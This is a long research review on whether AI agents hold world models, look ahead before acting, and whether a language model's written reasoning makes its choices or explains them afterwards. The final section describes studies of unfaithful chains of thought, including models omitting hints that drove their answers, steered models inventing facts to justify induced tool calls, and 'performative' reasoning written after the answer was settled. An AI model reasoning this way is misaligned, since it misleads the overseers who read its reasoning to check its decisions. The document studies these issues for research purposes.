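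Cifuentes also extended the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It holds even where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first move. It may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. How much its policy would reveal in that case is an open problem. A real buying agent is closer to this open case, since it sees delivery notices but not the supplier's warehouse.

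### Containing a model and using one

Suppose an agent answers the questions about the fast supplier from a stored table that lists "more than k" for the numbers 0 to 69 and "at most k" for 70 to 100. Its answers reveal the 70%, but it never predicts the outcome of an order. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem is therefore compatible with an agent that acts from habit.

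A table of stored answers becomes a less plausible explanation as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals increases doubly exponentially with depth, and an agent that copes with goals it has never met can't have a stored answer for each. But the proof needs only about one question per value of k for each transition, and a table could cover those. Experiments have to test whether an agent acts on the information it holds, as the grid-world study does by comparing language-model agents' beliefs with their moves.

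The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, which researchers have to establish separately. If an agent does very well on one familiar kind of task but fails on slightly different goals in the same environment, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the agent has learned.

### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

Researchers have also tested this by training networks on sequences from a world whose rules are known. In the best-known early example, Li and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. The transformers received only lists of moves, with no board. They nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe could read the current position from their internal activations.

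A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Richens and colleagues explain that researchers test for use by changing the board position represented inside the network and checking whether its moves change as if the real board had changed.

Producing legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, picks a legal move more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed testing longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations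 after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random journeys. After training, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time between places it had not seen paired before.

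| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations from the same state | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | ~100% | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | ~100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

For the detours, the researchers gave each turn the stated probability of being replaced by another legal turn chosen at random. They also drew the map implied by the random-journey network's routes, which contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random mistakes in following a correct map therefore don't fully explain the network's errors.

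These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks trained on shortest routes lacked the competence it assumes and reached their destinations only if nothing disturbed the journey. A model of the environment can also be useful without being coherent. The network trained on random journeys handled the detours well but treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time.

The same tests distinguished two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks that had looked alike on the older measures. The network trained on artificial games did well and kept playing almost perfectly after the researchers forced changes to its moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they forced such changes. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned more of the underlying structure from random or artificial data than from expert play or efficient routes.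 Experts encounter few of the situations that follow a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible seating. But when two different sets of clues leave the same seatings possible, a model should allow the same further clues after both, and GPT-4 scored only 21% on a test of this.

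### From Kepler to Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how trained networks generalise when they are fine-tuned, or trained further, on small sets of examples from a new task. An Othello network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The network seemed to have kept just enough of the position to find legal moves. Learning to predict moves first still helped a transformer judge which colour had more discs, which it did with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

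Their main experiment was about planets. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force between two bodies, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

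They then fine-tuned it to predict forces and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from all five samples.

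A smaller test used OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data included a great deal about physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

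Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to the way its data was encoded. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The tokens initially carried no information about which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, which turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could not work out a force that depends on them.

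Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it was given 100 past positions, but developed an internal representation of the forces when it was given only two. In Newton's mechanics, the next position over a short interval depends only on the last two, so a longer history mainly helps with fitting a curve.

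This reply shows that a transformer can learn the force law from positions alone. However, the researchers knew the physics when they limited the network to two positions, and with a longer history it went back to fitting curves. An agent could use a fitted ellipse to predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but it would need something like the force law to work out what happens if a rocket pushes the planet, which is a question about do(a).

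### Newer tests of language models

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what an action will lead to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that in 2024 even strong models predicted the exact next state of text games with only modest accuracy. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen on their own. In ENACT, a 2026 test that uses physical environments, frontier models were close to chance at working out the results of several steps, while people were highly accurate.

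Training on successful plans may not fix this. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) points out that models fine-tuned only on valid plans see no invalid actions in that training, so it isn't obvious that they would learn to recognise them. An agent can fill some gaps while it acts. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, models infer the rules of unfamiliar games as they play.

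*World Agent*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whether a model can keep a simulated world running. In one part, the model updates an explicit record of the world to reflect events in a continuing story, and has to keep causes, timing and simultaneous events consistent. In the other, it sees only part of the world, predicts how it will develop and acts towards a goal. Eight models scored steadily lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking causal relations. A buying agent would therefore probably do better if its harness kept an explicit record of orders, stock and deliveries than if it had to reconstruct them from its messages.

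## Do they look ahead before they act?

An agent looks ahead when it predicts the consequences of an action before taking it and uses that prediction to choose. An agent with an accurate model of its environment can still act from habit, without using the model to look ahead. Some game-playing programs certainly look ahead, because engineers wrote the procedure into their software.

### Search that engineers build in

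One such program is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program uses this network to choose a move:

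1. Starting from the current position, it follows a path through the tree of possible moves by both players. At each position it favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to high values so far, and that it has seldom tried.
2. When the path reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network estimates its value.
3. The program includes this value in the running average for every move along the path.
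4. After many such simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often, or draws one at random in proportion to the number of tries.

Suppose that capturing a bishop looks good at first, with a value of +0.6. The next three simulations go deeper, to positions where the opponent can take the queen, and give −0.8, −0.7 and −0.9. The average for the capture drops to −0.45. The program then simulates other moves, and a quiet move with an average of +0.1 may end up with the most simulations.

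AlphaZero represents several options, evaluates their consequences, and chooses based on those evaluations. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion conventional chess program, even though it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to know which position follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which learns this for itself. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, and another part predicts how those numbers would change after a given action. The network is trained only to make the numbers useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, so they need not describe the board completely. In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move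 and matched AlphaZero without being given the rules.

In both programs, training also shifts the network's own move probabilities towards the search's choices. MuZero still played well on Atari video games when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, so that the network alone chose the moves. They suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search. It might have learned good habits, or learned to look ahead internally.

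### A chess network without its search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. Its developers had trained its network on games that an earlier version played with search. The researchers switched the search off, so the network processed each position once and returned a probability for each move. It still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

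In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to a player who doesn't see the rook move. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for a single square with those from the altered position.

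The square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) mattered a great deal. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for even the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

Another experiment cut the connections through which the network seemed to compute what a piece could do from its future square. Cutting them for the rook, for example, should keep the network from detecting that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the corresponding connections for other types of piece had little effect.

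These interventions are causal evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues also found correlational evidence by training a probe to predict where the third move would land. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. The look-ahead they demonstrated covers the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

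They tested only puzzles that the network solved and followed only the best line of play in each, so they didn't show that it compares several lines, which deliberation would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

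Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same methods to puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. In those cases the network would fail the fourth test for deliberation, which requires the valuation to determine the action.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

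Leela's network learned from a program that searched. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with no search program to learn from and no built-in model of its environment. The agent learned from 250 million steps of playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

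The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did either. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately, so the agent was improving its plan before it moved. In some examples, it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

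To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed its activations to represent that it would never step on the squares of the short route and would start along the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. A similar change made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's own route and 4% to 32% for the box.

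There is causal evidence that the agent's plans, which extend to the end of the episode, guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates and rejects plans is weaker because it rests on individual examples. The network's design helps the agent plan, because its internal layout mirrors the grid and it runs three rounds of computation before every step. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in any environment, but their agent shows that model-free training can produce something closer to model-based control than to habit.

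### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models face a small planning problem when they write rhyming verse, because a line has to make sense and end on the right sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

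When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they injected a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", the model wrote a line that ended in it. Across 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" feature also made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

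This is causal evidence that the model plans across a line of about seven words and represents at least two candidate endings at once. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the planning in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires a hidden plan for a later word to cause the model both to write that word and to write something beforehand that suits it. In the paper's simplest case, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a" for the right reason, it must have settled on "accountant" one word early. Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less probable.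 In sentences where a model had wrongly failed to write "an", multiplying those features by five greatly improved its performance.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead to it any better than the original words did. The models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning, then retrieve the required rhyme sound near the end.

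Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion weights. In one test, they took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and shifted the activations on the last word of the first line by that amount. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a separate test, they gave each model second lines it had already written, without the first line or the last word, and let it finish them again. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even without the word it was supposed to rhyme with.

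The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues' test detects even a slight tendency of the earlier words to favour the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words favour the new rhyme more than the old words do. Changing the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line is weak evidence of a plan, because the model has to get the sound from there whether or not it plans. The effect on the words in between is more informative.

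Small models may not plan at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the intervention there on four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one test, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These results fit those of Maar and colleagues, who found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

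Most of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and planning increased with size in both studies that compared sizes. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because a model that learns from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Early planning tests and the Illusion of Thinking

Current models can also write a plan down, although researchers can sometimes use probes to detect a decision before the reasoning text begins. Researchers can test written plans without looking inside the model. PlanBench, a set of tests from Kambhampati's research group, gives a model a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and the model must produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, its best-known domain, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps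 the same structure but changes the names, so that a model can't rely on text about stacking blocks.

Early language models did badly on these tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that some could not solve a single disguised task. The Blocksworld problems were small, with at most five blocks, and needed at most 16 steps. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) also argued on theoretical grounds that a model can't do principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same amount of time to produce each token however hard the problem is. A chain of thought weakens this argument, because the model can write more tokens for a harder problem.

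In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these newer reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they started to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more.

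Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't get across under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The scoring still counted these as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models ran into output limits because they had to list every move, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

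The Tower of Hanoi is in any case a poor test of whether a model can find a plan, because a short, well-known rule gives every move. The difficulty lies in applying the rule again and again without a slip. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution falls as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
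| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. The Apple researchers' own results support this explanation. When they put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size, so finding the procedure was not what held them back. Models also made errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, which involves no planning.

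Slips and output limits don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The model may have seen far more Tower of Hanoi solutions in its training text. If so, it was recalling a plan for the first puzzle and failing to find one for the second.

### Where planning tests stand in 2026

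These results are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, unaided, solved an average of about 97% of the tasks on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the paper's own method, so a high score still depends on the model and how people use it.

Corrêa and colleagues wrote a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave conventional planners, which search for a plan systematically, 30 minutes for each task. Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition, was the best conventional planner. The researchers also made disguised versions of the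 tasks by replacing all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | Tasks solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro thus solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, and almost as many when the names meant nothing. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, for instance by noticing that a task had the structure of Sokoban. But recognition can't explain the result, because with the disguise it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it never did. It also wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

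Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. One of GPT-5's had 1,729 steps, more than the 1,023 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, so length alone was no longer an obstacle by then.

A long plan doesn't always require much look-ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This method always works and doesn't involve comparing options. The models did especially well in domains where the same patterns of action repeat. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the task unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini did better than the conventional planners in Floortile, where robots can trap themselves by painting the wrong tile first, so fixed methods are unlikely to explain all of its success.

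Conventional planners still use far less computation, often only seconds on a single processor, and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also need a complete formal description of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models one too, but in ARC-AGI-3 models get no rules.

Agents doing real work often have to plan while they are still discovering what they can do. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests this by giving models a very large collection of tools to explore and combine over many steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the tasks right, taking about 20 turns on each, while most other models stayed below 60% and Qwen3-8B solved none. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best scores in late 2026 are probably higher.

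## Does the written reasoning make the choice or explain it afterwards?

Before placing an order, a buying agent might write in its chain of thought that late parts are expensive, so it should choose the slow but reliable supplier. If this reasoning determines the choice, people can follow the model's deliberation by reading it. But the model may have settled on that supplier before it wrote anything and then produced reasons that fit, and the text could be the same either way.

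Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They doubted that explanations were faithful even before reasoning models existed, and the explanations they tested often weren't. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a biasing cue in the prompt could change a model's answer, while the model's explanation omitted the cue and gave other reasons. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short to test whether models needed them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, as Jia and Mu recount in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

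An unfaithful explanation may leave out the real cause of a model's answer, but the omission doesn't show when the model settled on that answer. Several studies from 2026 investigate the timing.

### How researchers locate a choice

One method is to record a model's activations at some point in many runs and train a probe to predict from them what the model eventually did.

Researchers can also force an answer by cutting the reasoning off partway, adding a phrase such as "the final answer is", and recording the probability of each option. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the model's preference develops. The commitment point is the place after which the preferred option no longer changes. A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop there, but it may not have made that decision yet.

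As with the Othello probes, researchers also have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information. One way is activation steering, which Maar and colleagues used to change rhymes. Here v is the average difference in activations between runs that ended in one action and runs that ended in the other, and researchers add a multiple of it to the activations h in a new run:

h′ = h + αv

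The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. If the push changes the action, and a push of similar size in an unrelated direction does not, then the information that v captures influences the action.

Researchers can also change the text, for example by pairing the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, and then check whether the action follows the prompt or the reasoning.

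### Tool calls that a probe can predict

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether to call a tool, a decision that agents face constantly. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of cases, When2Call and BFCL. Each case has a user's request and a list of tools. In some cases a tool fits the request, and in others the model should do something else, such as admit that it can't help.

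The researchers trained a simple probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token. Given one run that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the tool-call run higher more than 90% of the time, for both models and both test sets. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in more than 80% of cases.

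They then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, the action changed in the following share of 100 new cases per direction:

| Model | Test set | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the action.

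When steering changed the action, the reasoning text usually changed to match. In one case, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it described the same mismatch, then reasoned that the user might want the volume control after all, and set the volume to 100. In another, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. When steered away from using it, the model reasoned at length about whether it needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information.

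Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning, and their classifications matched for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B add a tool call. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default settings or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Steering away from tools more often led to long hedging. In many cases, steering did not change the choice, though the reasoning was sometimes much longer than usual.

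These results show that a model can argue fluently for an action that researchers induced by changing its activations. They are weaker evidence that it normally decides before it reasons. A probe may succeed because the request itself makes one action likely. For example, if the only available tool is a volume control and the user requests a song, the model probably won't call the tool. The probe may be detecting that mismatch rather than a decision.

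The steering experiment also didn't isolate the moment before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed v from that moment but kept adding it while the model wrote, so the push could also act through the text. There is some sign that it did. With reasoning switched off, the same push changed Qwen3-4B's action in 18% to 29% of cases, less than with reasoning in every comparison. The text may have given reasons for the new action that made the model more likely to choose it, or the push may have had more effect because it was applied to more tokens.

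### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a choice forms depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 versions of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted each model's final answer from its unfinished chain of thought in three ways: using probes, forcing the model to answer early, and having a second language model read the text so far and say which answer, if any, it had reached. If the probe could predict the answer long before the second model could, the tested model was writing as though it were still undecided, which the paper calls performative reasoning.

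On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, but the reader could identify the answer from the written reasoning only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text reflected its progress on hard questions less completely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

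One recall question was about what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version. At step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

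Expressions of doubt were also partly informative. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In these responses, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation less than half as often per step as in the others. Within a single response, though, such remarks didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

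To see how much of the text the models needed, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. According to the team's own summary, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, this cut tokens by 68% on recall questions while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and by 33% on the science questions with no loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* explains that "performative" does not mean deceptive, because training only requires the text to be useful to the model.

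How hard a question is depends on the model. The smallest DeepSeek model in the study, with 1.5 billion weights, started near chance on the same recall questions and needed its reasoning to reach an answer. Models stronger than DeepSeek-R1 may therefore settle on an answer early for many questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to work through.

Tool calls may also have been so predictable because reasoning changes a model's choice of tool less than it changes other kinds of answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced Qwen3-4B and other models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's preferred answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end in 98% of cases when it had to pick a tool, compared with 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for mathematics problems with numerical answers.

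Jia and Mu measured the same contrast by inserting errors. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Changing a number or an operation led Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Fewer of the inserted errors led to wrong answers in a small DeepSeek model trained to reason.

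A wrong answer shows that the model relied on the corrupted step, but a correct answer could mean either that it didn't use the text or that it corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these two cases apart. Depending on its instructions, that model attributed between 4% and 89% of the correct answers to the first case. The evidence that hard problems depend on the text is therefore stronger than the evidence that easy ones don't.

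### When a probe reads the next word

A model that weighs several candidate answers has to write their names, and its activations encode each name just before it appears. A probe that detects this may seem to have found a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. It examined Qwen3.5-4B just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at points where it hadn't yet named the right one. A probe trained to identify the candidate the model was about to name was right 97% of the time. A probe trained to identify the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected by chance.

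In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's internal state before one candidate's name with its state before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed, so which candidate it was about to mention was largely separate from its conclusion.

Han and colleagues got different results on MMLU questions, and these results support Boppana and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, probes could read the final answer far better than the next option the text would mention, even before the text had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting which option was true. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say which of these accounts for the difference.

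*Why2Speak* (2026) points out a further problem with probes late in the reasoning. By then the model has already written its explanation, and the activations may contain a copy of it. Finding the stated reason with a probe at the end therefore doesn't show that the reason was there before the model wrote it down.

### An agent on a grid

Unlike a multiple-choice question, an agent's task usually involves surroundings that the agent can misjudge. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tested OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b on a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers compared the move it made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to act immediately.

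They wanted to know whether the agent's moves fitted its own beliefs and values. From its activations, they estimated a probability q(s) for each state s, meaning each combination of the agent's position, the key and the door. From its choices, they inferred how much it seemed to value the state that each move led to, V(s, a). If the agent makes move a, the belief-action gap is

R = max Σ q(s) V(s, a′) − Σ q(s) V(s, a)

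The maximum is over all available moves a′, and both sums are over the possible states. The gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the move that is best according to its own beliefs.

Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance it is on one square and a 20% chance it is on another. Moving up is worth 5 from the first square and 0 from the second. Moving right is worth 2 from the first and 4 from the second. On average, moving up is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, and moving right is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. If the agent moves right, the gap between the best move and the one it chose is 1.6. An agent that is badly mistaken about where it is can still have a gap of zero, if it chooses the best move given its beliefs.

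Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. The agent's decoded beliefs became less certain, however. Their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible states, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. On new states, the probe's most likely position was exactly right 13% of the time after reasoning, compared with 35% before. Reasoning seems to have improved how the agent used its beliefs to choose actions, rather than the beliefs themselves.

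Both measurements are rough. On new states, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Values that fit the moves better tend to make the gap smaller, so part of the fall may come from the estimates. The rise in uncertainty may also matter less than it seems, because the grid remains in the context and the agent can look up its position again even if the last few reasoning tokens no longer encode it clearly.

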